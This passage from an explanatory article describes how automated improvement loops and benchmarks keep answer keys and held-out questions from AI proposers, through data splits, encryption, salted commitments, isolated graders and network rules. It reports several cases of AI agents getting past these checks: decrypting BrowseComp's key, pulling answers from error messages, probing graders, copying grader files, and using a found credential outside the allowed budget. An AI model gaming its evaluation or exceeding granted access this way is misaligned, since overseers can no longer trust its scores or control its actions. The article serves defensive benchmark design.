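# Keeping answer keys and held-out questions away from automated design proposers

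## The automated improvement loop and the questions it is scored on

An automated improvement loop is a program that makes changes to an AI system, tests each changed version on questions with known answers, and keeps the versions that score best. A language model usually writes the changes, which may be to a prompt, an agent's code or the recipe for training a model. A loop can go through hundreds of changes without a person reading any, so the score is the only check on whether they help. If the model writing the changes can see the answers, or can work out from its feedback which changes suit those particular questions, the score keeps rising while the system gets no better at its task.

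Most research on such loops is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, the methods by which these systems judge their own output, and 82% of them date from 2026. The survey argues that every loop substitutes some signal for human judgment and can get no better than that signal. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools that turn a fixed language model into an agent. Other loops rewrite training recipes. In the basic "autoresearch" loop that *Rehearse* (2026) starts from, an agent suggests a change, trains a model with it from start to finish, and keeps the change only if the measured result improves.

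### One round of the loop

The proposer is the program that suggests changes, and each changed version it produces is a candidate. In each round, the proposer reviews earlier attempts and writes one or more candidates. The evaluator, meaning the grading code and the machine it runs on, then gives each candidate a set of questions and compares its answers with the answer key, which holds reference answers, labels or hidden tests, depending on the task. The evaluator returns feedback to the proposer, ranging from a single number to complete logs. The last step is promotion, the decision to replace the current system with a candidate. If no candidate looks good enough, the current system stays. The next round starts from the system now in place, and the loop continues until its budget runs out.

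Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, write one step of this process as

A(t+1) = S( f(history up to t), C )

Here A(t) is the agent at step t, S is the proposer, and C is the background material it starts with, such as a task description and documentation. The history contains every earlier version along with its inputs, outputs and scores. The function f, which they call the observation interface, determines which past versions the proposer sees, whether it gets full logs or summary statistics, and whether it sees raw questions or only averages. Many ways of protecting a benchmark amount to choosing f, but information also reaches the proposer by routes that f doesn't cover.

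### Three sets of questions

A loop that uses only one set of questions cannot distinguish a better agent from one that has memorised the set. Careful designs therefore split the questions into three sets. The proposer may see results on the search set while it works. The loop uses the selection set to choose among candidates, and the proposer sees neither its questions nor its answers. The sealed test set stays unused until every choice is final, and then provides the reported score.

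*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models do the proposer's job, follows this plan closely and calls the sets development, validation and test. For development questions, the proposer gets the inputs, the outcome of each case and a trace of what the agent did. For validation questions, it gets only an aggregate score. It may make at most the equivalent of four full passes through each of these two sets. A trusted server runs the test questions only after the proposer has nominated its final candidate.

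| | Search set | Selection set | Sealed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer sees | questions, result on each, transcripts; in some designs the answers too | at most a total score or the promotion decision | nothing during the search |
| Candidate sees | question text | question text | question text, after the search has ended |
| Evaluator sees | questions and answer key | questions and answer key | questions and answer key |

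The candidate is the weak point in this scheme because it runs code that the proposer wrote and must read every selection question to answer it. Keeping the selection set from the proposer therefore requires controlling both what the proposer can open and what a candidate can send back.

### Two rounds of an invented example

Suppose a company has 500 questions with known answers and an agent that answers questions about its technical manuals. It puts 100 of the questions in the search set, 200 in the selection set and 200 in the sealed test set. The proposer may read everything about the search set, including the reference answers. At the start, the agent correctly answers 52 of the 100 search questions and 104 of the 200 selection questions.

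In round one the proposer reads the 48 failed transcripts. In many of them the agent answered from the first page its search tool returned, and in nine it had the right number but left out the unit. The proposer writes two candidates. A opens three pages before it answers, and B checks its answer for a missing unit. On the selection set A gets 112 right and B gets 107, so the loop promotes A. Depending on the design, the proposer is told both totals or only that A won. A's five-question lead could easily be luck, because an agent that would get 55% of all such questions right will score between 103 and 117 on a random 200 about two times in three.

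Round two starts from A, which answers 58 of the search questions correctly. Candidate C adds B's unit check to A. Candidate D adds a glossary of abbreviations to A's prompt, and because the proposer had access to the search answers, a dozen of the glossary's entries amount to answers to search questions. C scores 66 on the search set and D scores 75. On the selection set, where those entries don't help, C scores 118 and D scores 111. The loop promotes C, but it would have promoted D if it had used the search scores.

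The company stops there and runs the original agent and C once each on the sealed questions. The original scores 105 and C scores 113, a gain of eight questions, compared with fourteen on the selection set. Some of that difference is noise in the totals, but some arises because C was chosen for its score on 200 particular questions, and any luck in that score does not carry over to new ones.

### Stolen answers and fitted candidates

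That example involved no cheating. Suppose instead that the selection key is in a folder that candidates can read while they run. In round three, a candidate opens the folder, looks up every question and scores 200 out of 200. Or it looks up only thirty hard questions and scores a plausible 140. Either way, the proposer has obtained answers through its candidate, and the score measures access to a file. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. A candidate can also do this without the answers, for instance by overwriting the function that computes its score. Running the grading code in a process that the candidate cannot access guards against such tampering, and that process is a sensible place to keep the key as well.

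Adaptive overfitting can happen even if the proposer never sees the answers. Suppose the folder is locked, and the loop runs for two hundred rounds and reports the selection totals after each one. The proposer builds on the variants whose totals went up. Some went up because they handle questions about manuals better. Others went up because of quirks in those 200 questions, such as a phrasing that happens to suit eleven of them, and later candidates inherit these accidental gains along with the real improvements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear example. An agent running the model GLM-5.2 trained legitimate classifiers, then wrote a script that called the grading service with one decision threshold after another and kept those with the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The log shows 128 calls, and the script needed only the accuracy figures they returned, not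 the labels.

An optimizer can game a test without intending to. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer need not represent an evaluator's weakness, since keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to select for those that exploit it. The same selection can also favor outputs that scored well by luck.

Shah and Kathrotia list benchmark cheating and overfitting as a single failure mode, but distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ. Encrypting the answer key and keeping it on a separate machine can prevent theft but not overfitting, because a candidate can overfit without seeing the key. Coarser feedback and fresh questions reduce overfitting. A sealed test set will also expose it, unless the candidate can reach the sealed key and score well that way. The two problems overlap, since a long enough series of scores can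 reveal the hidden labels.

### How information gets back to the proposer

The simplest way for answers to leak is through the files that the proposer starts with, sometimes in a form that doesn't look like an answer key. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses three scripts to scan its agents' starting files for leaked answers. The scripts look for identifiers of held-out items, high-precision numbers from answer keys, names of winning methods, tuned parameter values, and code that could reconstruct the held-out split. On coding benchmarks, the version history may also leak answers because it may contain the human programmer's fix.

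*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting the proposer's own folder is not enough. In its load-balancing task, a program has to place work without seeing the next recorded workload. The proposer could not read the workload data from its sandbox, but the candidate programs it submitted ran where the file was readable, and some read it. A word blocklist did not help, because a program can assemble a file path from pieces. The eventual fix put an empty directory where the private data had been.

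When questions or good solutions are public, a system with network access could look them up. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the proposer's web tools by default and normally run candidates without a connection. The proposer's container still needs a connection to reach the language model, so there they rely partly on instructing the proposer not to look up results, which is much weaker protection than having no connection.

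Programmers need error messages and printed output to fix bugs, but both can reveal the evaluator's inputs to the proposer. In the same load-balancing task, the evaluator returned whatever a candidate printed, and it replayed the same workloads in the same order every time. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates had the answers written into their code. An exception message can leak inputs in the same way, because the program that raises the exception can choose the text. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns only the exception's type and its location in the program when a candidate crashes, with a diagnostic message if the evaluator itself rejected the program. It stores printed text and full tracebacks but withholds them from the proposer, which can still retrieve the code of every earlier candidate. Withholding this output makes debugging slower.

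The loop exists to give the proposer scores, but more detailed scores reveal more about the questions. A total score on 200 questions has only 201 possible values, while per-question results are 200 separate facts that let a proposer tune its candidates to individual questions it has never read. Transcripts reveal even more. They are the most useful thing a proposer can have on the search set, but a transcript of a selection question usually contains the question, and quite possibly the passage with the answer.

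A failure diagnosis is a compromise in which the proposer gets a description of what went wrong in a failed attempt instead of the question's answer. Its safety depends on who writes it and what the writer has seen. "The agent confused gross and net weight" is a fair hint about a class of errors, but "the agent should have read the second column of the weight table" nearly gives away the answer. Ordinary task descriptions can leak answers too. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract figures from datasheets, a late code review found that the people preparing the tasks had paraphrased answers into a free-text description field. For most of the claims under test, the agent could read the numeric answer there. The code that assembled the agent's prompt also copied in each claim's whole specification, including the correct value and the scoring tolerance. The fix limited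 the prompt to an explicit list of permitted fields.

Even a designer who cuts off all of these channels still has to decide which candidates to promote. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a channel in its own right, and counts the resulting dependence on the test set among three sources of false promotions. With two candidates a round, the loop can promote one, the other, or neither. That makes nine possible histories after two rounds and 59,049 after ten, and what the proposer writes next can depend on which history occurred. These decisions reveal much less information than a list of per-question results would, but a working loop cannot reduce that information to zero, because the proposer has to know which system it is now supposed to improve.

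## Encrypted answer keys in BrowseComp and First Proof

Benchmark authors who want other people to run their benchmark have to distribute the answers. When they post the answers online as ordinary text, search engines index them and AI developers' crawlers collect them as training data. Encrypting the answers is a simple remedy. Anyone can still download the file, but only someone with the password can read it. A model trained on the encrypted file learns no answers from it, a web search won't turn up its contents, and a researcher looking through the repository won't read the answers by accident.

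Encryption works well against readers who look only at what they are given. But an agent with a browser and a code interpreter can find the file, look for the password and run the decryption. For outsiders to grade their own runs, the authors have to publish the password or hand it out, and then the agent may be able to get it too.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make a similar distinction in *Benchmark Contamination*. They describe four types of contamination in which a model learns a test's answers in training. The training data may contain the test item itself, the document its writer worked from, the later outcome that the item asks the model to predict, or so many similar items that the model learns the pattern. In a fifth type, the model gets the answer during the evaluation. They argue that holding back a test set prevents only the first type. Encryption holds answers back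 while still distributing them, so it doesn't prevent the other three types that occur in training, and its value against the fifth depends on where the password is kept.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025 to test web research agents. It has 1,266 questions, which the writers aimed to make hard to answer but with short answers that are easy to verify, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The same paper uses 120 of the questions, 60 to develop an agent and 60 to validate it. Both this kind of work and grading any run require readable answers, so people who use BrowseComp need a way to decrypt them.

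In 2026 an agent got past the encryption as well. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's model detected that it was under evaluation, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that this happened, and one event can't establish how often it happens. But it is enough to show that an encrypted key is not safe from an agent with access to both the file and the means to decrypt it.

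Even an agent that can't decrypt anything may find a copy that someone else has decrypted. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, point out that any user with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, can re-upload it publicly. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents retrieved copies of the dataset from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by roughly 15%. Exposure can be far greater on older benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions.

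### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) needed encryption for only about a week. The eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and none of the answers had appeared online or in a talk. They posted the encrypted answers on the project's website and invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system, including systems with full web access. They released the answers on February 13, 2026.

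This use of encryption is much stronger than BrowseComp's, because nobody outside the team needed the password while the test was running. An agent could download the file, but there was no published password for it to find. However, the questions work only once, since they are now public along with their answers. An improvement loop also couldn't use the arrangement as it stands, because it needs a score every round and First Proof's answers are proofs that experts have to read.

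Encrypting the answers did not protect the questions, which the team had already shown to AI companies. To choose the ten questions, they had tested about twenty on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but they report that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that preliminary tests for the next round used only models available with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no copy of the query. This excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from those tests.

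The organisers also ran the second batch themselves, testing four AI systems, each on a fresh cloud machine, and published the problems, solutions and logs afterwards. In the first batch, participants had run their own systems, and the organisers couldn't verify that no person had helped. Encryption could not have shown that the systems worked autonomously, which the organisers rate as "not verified" for the first batch and "near-guaranteed" for the second.

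### Committing to a key before the run

Outsiders may also want to know that the organisers didn't change the answers after seeing the results. If the key is secret, the company in the earlier example could edit four of the reference answers after seeing its favourite candidate fail eleven questions, and nobody else could tell.

A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable. Before the run, the company puts the answer file through a hash function and publishes the result. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. After the run, the company releases the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string. Changing a single letter of the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

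Posting an encrypted file can serve the same purpose, but only if the organisers later release the password as well as the answers. The encryption method must also prevent one file from opening into two different texts with two different passwords, which some common methods don't guarantee. This mattered little for First Proof because an expert can judge a proof on its merits, whereas an answer of "C" in a multiple-choice key offers much less to judge.

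Hashing can also fail to protect a multiple-choice key, because a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess it. If the company publishes a separate hash for each of 200 answers, and each answer is A, B, C or D, an agent can recover the whole key by hashing the four letters and comparing the results with the published list. Adding the question number to each answer before hashing raises the work to 800 hashes, which a computer can still do almost instantly.

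Hashing all 200 answers together as one string is better, since there are 4^200 possible strings, or about 2.6 × 10^120. But a capable agent can start its search from its own answers. If all but three of them are right, the key is one of about 36 million strings that differ from the agent's in at most three places. An ordinary computer can hash all of those in about a minute and find the one that matches.

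The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the organiser adds to the answer before hashing:

c = SHA-256(r, a)

Here a is the answer, r is the salt and c is the published commitment. With a random 32-byte salt, an agent testing the guess "C" would have to try it with up to 2^256 salts, which is infeasible. The organiser must keep the salt secret until the answers are released, unlike in password storage, where a website usually keeps the salt next to the hash.

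Each separately hashed answer needs its own salt. If all 200 share one, equal answers produce equal hashes, so the published hashes fall into four groups, one for each distinct answer, and anyone who knows a few answers can work out the rest. Separate salts also let the organiser reveal one disputed answer without revealing the others.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses a commitment in a benchmark of medical physics calculations. Nusrat publishes the programs that generate the questions, the grader and a practice set, but derives the random seeds for 1,200 test questions from a secret 32-byte key. A published SHA-256 commitment fixes the parameters of those questions, and hashes of the released software fix their wording and the grading. The secret key acts as a salt, because someone with only the public programs doesn't know which seeds to run. If the test set leaks, a new key can be used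 to generate another.

A commitment proves only that the answer key hasn't changed, not that its answers are correct. After the test runs, Nusrat found two points on which some radiation-shielding questions contradicted the professional report they were based on, or left a factor unspecified. Of the nine answers from the four best models that the grader marked wrong, four had followed the report on these points. Nusrat kept the frozen grading and reported the effect of the two errors. That seems right, since a silent correction would have defeated the purpose of the commitment. A commitment also doesn't show that nobody saw the answers early, since an organiser can still leak the key after committing to it.

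More elaborate cryptography can let outsiders check a benchmark's answers while keeping them private. *EnigmaForge* (2026) mentions a benchmark called P4Bench that does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

### How often agents find the answers online

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how often agents solved a task by finding its solution. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people checked every successful case that CAISI reports. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, the agent succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in open-source software, the figure was at least 0.1%. Both figures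 are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

These percentages are based on very small counts. CAISI found four such successes on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and two on SWE-bench Verified, both by o3. All of these agents had internet access, and the two models that succeeded on Cybench were among the more recent and capable ones tested. CAISI also saw many more attempts to cheat than successes. The rates come from particular 2025 models under particular conditions, so they are a poor guide to what a newer model would do.

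Looking up solutions, even rarely, matters more in an improvement loop than in an ordinary evaluation, where a 0.3% success rate from it hardly changes the average. In a loop, a candidate that finds a general way to fetch answers is likely to win its round and pass the method on to its descendants. If each candidate had a 0.3% chance of finding such a method, a run of 300 candidates would have about a 59% chance of including at least one that did. The chance per candidate is an assumption, since CAISI counted single attempts at tasks, but the calculation shows why a low rate in one-off tests is not very reassuring for a loop.

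CAISI's response, described in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), is mainly to limit access. The center now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, and in its hacking evaluations it allows package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. It also suggests that benchmark developers share written solutions only on request. A developer can go further and never distribute the answers, as in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

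### Private questions and public designs

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) should stay private, while its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does) should be public.

Their first argument for private content is that developers train models on much of the internet. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. They also use an economic model to argue that a developer who knows exactly what is on a test can gain by preparing for those items alone, and that uncertainty about the items makes this less worthwhile. They acknowledge that this result depends on the economic model's assumptions, and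 that openness does better under some of them.

The case for a public design is that a score means little if nobody knows what it measures. Truong and colleagues point to the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They note that AI tests are harder to keep secret because every run of a commercial model sends its provider the full text of the questions.

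Keeping a benchmark private makes it much harder for outsiders to check. Truong and colleagues discuss SEAL, Scale AI's set of private leaderboards. Other researchers can't reproduce SEAL's results or study which questions a model got wrong, and Scale AI also sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. Some outsiders may also have access to a private benchmark. According to the first First Proof paper, OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to a subset of its problems and solutions.

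The most serious drawback of encrypting an answer key is probably that it hides mistakes in the key. Nusrat cites an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of clinical calculations, that flagged 27.3% of the test questions as likely to have wrong labels. Auditors can't find such errors without seeing the labels. Open records also helped on SWE-bench Verified, where agents could read future fixes in a project's version history. The benchmark's maintainers had published logs of the runs on its leaderboard, so outsiders could go back and assess the damage.

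Some developers therefore publish their answer keys and accept the exposure. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes its grading tests and reference solutions in the public release. Its developers plan to replace the tasks periodically, and they offer optional canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help people detect whether a later training crawl has collected the files. This may be reasonable for comparing finished models, but it is a bad fit for an improvement loop with network access, because the proposer could download the solutions in the first round.

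The argument for private content is therefore stronger for a loop than for a leaderboard, and the practical problem is how to let outsiders check that content. CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. This exposes some errors and gives away only part of the test, but outsiders can't find wrong answers in the part that stays hidden. They can check all of First Proof's second batch because the organisers published everything after the tests, but doing so used up all ten problems. According to the first paper, a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few such questions a year. Nusrat's generators can replace a used test set with very little effort, but only in fields where a program can write both the question and its answer.

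## Answer keys kept on the evaluator's machine in the Meta-Agent Challenge

A host-only answer key stays on the evaluator's machine, so the proposer has no encrypted file to find and decrypt. The proposer submits a candidate and receives results. Whether the key stays secret depends on what the candidate's code can read while it runs and what the evaluator sends back.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that uses a host-only key to test whether coding agents can build other agents. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex has 12 or 24 hours, depending on the field, to write a program that answers questions by calling a fixed language model. The coding agent, called the meta-agent in the paper, is the proposer, and each version of its program is a candidate. The fixed model is fairly weak (Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5), so the proposer has plenty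 of room to raise the score by designing a better program.

They write the proposer's goal as

A* = argmax Score(A, D_test)

Here A ranges over the programs that the proposer could write within its limits on time and model calls, and D_test is the test set. During development, the proposer can measure only Score(A, D_eval), the score on a separate development set, so it has to rely on that score and the test score rising together.

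| Field | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 from AIME, an American school contest, 2022–2023 | 60 from AIME 2024–2025 |
| Graduate-level science | 591 from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 from GPQA Diamond |
| Competitive programming | 732 from LiveCodeBench | 323 from LiveCodeBench |
| Software repair | 250 from SWE-bench Verified | 250 others from SWE-bench Verified |
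| Command-line work | Terminal Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

The development questions are a search set, and the test questions are a sealed test set. The challenge has no selection set because the proposer chooses which candidate to submit.

### Two containers and a late secret

A container is an isolated environment on a computer, with its own files. The proposer works in one container. This container has a specification for the program the proposer must write and a helper for calling the model. A second container runs the evaluation service and holds the answers to both the development and test questions.

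To try a candidate, the proposer asks the service to run it on the development set. The service loads the candidate, gives it the questions and grades its answers. It returns the accuracy, the number correct and whether the candidate got each question right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a proposer could use the per-question results to recover the development answers by guessing repeatedly. Partly for that reason, Lu and colleagues restrict which parts of the service the proposer may use.

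The test set needs a stronger barrier. The service scores test questions only if the request includes a secret string, which is in the script that runs the final evaluation. The benchmark copies this script into the proposer's container only after development has ended, so the proposer can't find the secret by searching its files during development.

The evaluation container also has a proxy, a program that relays every call a candidate makes to the language model. It enforces the quota and logs the calls. Without it, a candidate could use a stronger model unnoticed and score higher without a better design. A scan checks the proposer's Python files for forbidden imports and network connections, and after each trial an auditing agent looks for violations that the other defences missed.

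These measures protect only the benchmark's own copy of the answers. The test questions come from public benchmarks, and in the science tasks the proposer and its final program may each run up to 2,500 web searches. A search can turn up a copy of the benchmark itself, as Han and colleagues found with Perplexity's agents. The AIME tasks rely partly on an instruction not to download test questions. The underlying models may also have seen these benchmarks in training, a risk Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

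### Answers in the error messages

While Lu and colleagues were building the benchmark, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex recovered all 591 development questions in the science field, along with their answers, without being instructed to look for a leak. It got them through the error messages that the service returned when a candidate crashed.

An error message can contain only what the crashing program could read, so the candidate must have had access to the answers. The container boundary separated the proposer from the key, but the candidate ran on the same side as the key. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' load-balancing task had the same weakness.

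The published design's general fix is to have the service return only limited feedback to the proposer's container. Lu and colleagues don't describe a more specific fix, but AgenticEvolve's rule of withholding the text of error messages would close this channel.

A second precaution is to copy only each question's number and text into the candidate's input, so that the input contains no answers. The candidate needs nothing else from the evaluator's records, because the benchmark's specification requires it to take numbered questions and return numbered answers. The evaluator must also keep the candidate from reading the answer key directly from the disk.

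The leak didn't reach the test questions because the agent couldn't run a candidate on them without the secret, which was not yet in its container. A program with all 591 stolen answers written into it would have had an excellent development score but no advantage on the 198 test questions, because the test's science questions come from a different benchmark.

The late secret works against this kind of leak because the proposer needs to read what one candidate sends back before it can use the information in the next. By the time a candidate is given the test questions, the proposer has finished and can't read that candidate's error messages. But a candidate that could read the answers during the final test could submit them directly. The secret doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator must still keep the test answers away from the running candidate.

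The same leak would be serious in an improvement loop that promoted candidates based on their development scores, even if the test set stayed sealed. The problem would show up on the test set only after the loop had used up its budget.

### What the agents achieved

Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of coding agent and field, with three runs of each. In five combinations, the agent's average beat that of a program written by people. Claude models produced four of these, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro produced the other.

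Some of these wins are small. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 74.4% on AIME against 73.3% for the human baseline, a difference of less than one question out of 60. Its lead in competitive programming was also less than one question out of 323. The clearest win was on Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% against 32.6%, a difference of about six of the 89 tasks.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same agent. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation across the three runs was above 10 percentage points, compared with at most 5.3 points for the human-written programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0% on the science test. Lu and colleagues trace several zero scores to programs that hadn't saved partial answers when time ran out. With so much variation, three runs are too few to rank agents whose averages are close.

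In the logs, the number of times an agent called the evaluation service had little relation to its final score. Agents that left longer gaps between calls and worked for longer overall tended to do better. This evidence is only correlational, and stronger models may simply work that way, but it suggests a designer could cap the number of evaluations without lowering scores much. A cap would also give the proposer fewer chances to extract information about the questions.

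### The auditing agent

The auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, has access to the files of a single trial and reads the final program, any files submitted with it, and the log of the proposer's session. Its instructions list eight kinds of cheating, including answers written into the code, repeated guesses at the same question, attempts to change the recorded score, and high scores from programs too simple to reach them legitimately. It labels each trial clean, suspicious or cheating, and gives evidence for the label.

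To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating. The agents almost always refused when told outright to attack the evaluation, so the researchers instead withheld the credential that the candidate program needed to call its language model. This left the agent with no straightforward way to complete the task. It broke the rules in seven of eight trials and still produced a valid program in the eighth. The auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight.

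Perfect agreement on eight trials is weak evidence that the auditor is reliable, because it is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 63%. Only one trial was clean, so the check provides almost no information about how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent. An agent with no working model may also cheat more obviously than one trying to add a few points to a respectable score.

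In the main experiment, the auditor flagged five of the 117 trials. Lu and colleagues report that the other defences stopped every attempt and that no flagged trial gained a higher test score by cheating. The scores are consistent with this. Three of the flagged trials used GPT-5.3-Codex and scored 1.7% on AIME, 6.0% on software repair and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench, each lower than the same agent's other two runs in that field. The auditor may have missed other attempts.

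### Testing the locks separately

The Meta-Agent Challenge uses all its defences at once, so its results can't show how much each one contributes. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) switched two defences on and off in a controlled comparison. Their agents edit the code for training a machine-learning model to raise its test score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether film reviews are positive.

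By default, the agent can edit the folder that holds everything, including the scoring script and the held-out test data. It can therefore cheat by changing the script or by letting the training program read the test data. The first lock computes the score with a clean copy of the script from outside the folder. The second stops the training program from reading the test data.

Atinafu and Cohen tried both kinds of cheating with scripted attacks, running 120 episodes for each of two language models under each combination of locks. They also ran 240 episodes per model and combination with ordinary agents, which were asked to improve the score in a prompt that didn't mention cheating. The success rates were the same for both models.

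| Locks in use | Scripted change to the scoring script | Scripted reading of test data | Ordinary agents: successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring script | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks mainly confirm that each lock works as intended. They also show that neither can replace the other.

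The ordinary agents tried to change the scoring in about half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data. With the clean script in use, none of their changes affected the score. They may have kept editing their own copy of the script, but the evaluator no longer used it.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to what a current proposer would do. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old. Atinafu and Cohen also count any patch to the scoring script as an attempt, so a clumsy edit by a weak model would count. The figure also pools two kinds of agent with different set-ups, which may have behaved quite differently.

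Using the clean scoring script increased the ordinary agents' median running time by about 25 to 31%. Both locks together added only about 2% when a control agent made no changes. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to ordinary agents running more evaluations, each of which triggers extra checks. The slowdown for a loop that tests many candidates would probably be closer to 25 to 31% than to 2%, although it would depend on how long training takes compared with scoring.

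The lock on the test data intercepts file operations within the running program, and Atinafu and Cohen note that it can miss a read by a second program that the first one starts. The Meta-Agent Challenge's container boundary avoids this gap because neither program can read a file that is kept outside the container.

### The same measures with larger models

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, ran a similar comparison using 13 much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks require several steps with data, logs or code, and the agents have no network access. In the ordinary set-up, 6.5% of runs involved an exploit. With four protective measures, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%).

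Thaman also tested each measure alone. Running the grader outside the agent's environment, with strict checks on the format of its output and write protection for the evaluation files, reduced the exploit rate to 3.8%. Removing files that the task didn't require reduced it to 4.1%, checking each intermediate step to 4.4%, and randomising file names or adding a unique marker to each task to 5.2%. If the four worked independently, together they would leave about 1.3%, so they seem to complement one another well.

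In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large service log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it found a list of the correct records in a folder of the grader's data and copied it, finishing in two steps. When Thaman removed that folder from the environment, the same agent did the search properly.

Good behaviour on easy tasks was limited evidence of good behaviour on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks but used them in 1.8% of runs on harder versions. That increase is too small to be statistically reliable, but the rate rose for all 13 models, which is convincing. This pattern matters for improvement loops because further gains usually become harder to find as the system gets better.

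### Network rules in RSIGym

A loop that trains models may need services on many machines, so its designers have to control network connections as well as files. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which an agent improves a language model, its harness or both. The agent works in a small container and uses remote services to train, run and evaluate models. Each run has its own access key, and every service checks the key's permissions and remaining budget before doing any work.

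RSIGym separates the agent from the evaluation system but lets it see the questions. Each evaluation returns the result on every task with full transcripts, and the final score uses tasks that the agent has already seen. Meng and colleagues therefore warn that their scores are not held-out results. The warning applies to some very large gains, such as the rise from 31.67% to 97.78% on AIME that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved. Without a held-out set, we can't tell how much of that gain would carry over to new questions.

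In one run, Claude Opus 5 worked in an offline container, and the cloud machines it could use for computation could connect only to RSIGym's services and software package download sites. The agent could change only the training data for a model that Meng and colleagues then tested on Terminal-Bench.

Early in the run, the agent tried to make an evaluation send its requests to a machine the agent controlled, which would have recorded them. The network rules blocked the connection. Such requests contain whatever the harness sends to the model, so in a benchmark with secret questions they would reveal the questions. In RSIGym the agent could already read full transcripts, so it is unclear how much more it would have learned.

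The agent went on to train nine versions of the model, and its final choice succeeded on 21 of 267 attempts, compared with 28 for the starting model. The isolation may not have caused the drop, because a run with internet access and the same restriction to training data also finished below the starting model, by five attempts. One run of each is too few to tell how the network rules affected the score.

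In a different run with network access, Opus 5 found the credential its agent used to call the underlying language model, which was stored in the agent's own container. It used the credential to send 15 successful requests to models outside RSIGym's budget and permissions. The requests cost about six cents in total, but they bypassed both the spending limit and the rule that allowed only one model as a source of training data. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the equivalent risk is that a candidate could use a leaked credential to bypass the proxy.

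A monitoring agent caught this during the run. It follows each agent's actions and use of every service, and reports anything unusual. Meng and colleagues stopped the run before the agent had submitted a system, and excluded the run from their results. An audit after the run could also have disqualified the system, but too late to stop the agent from using the extra models.

Weak isolation can cause harm beyond a false score. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached outside their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

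### Weak graders behind a hidden key

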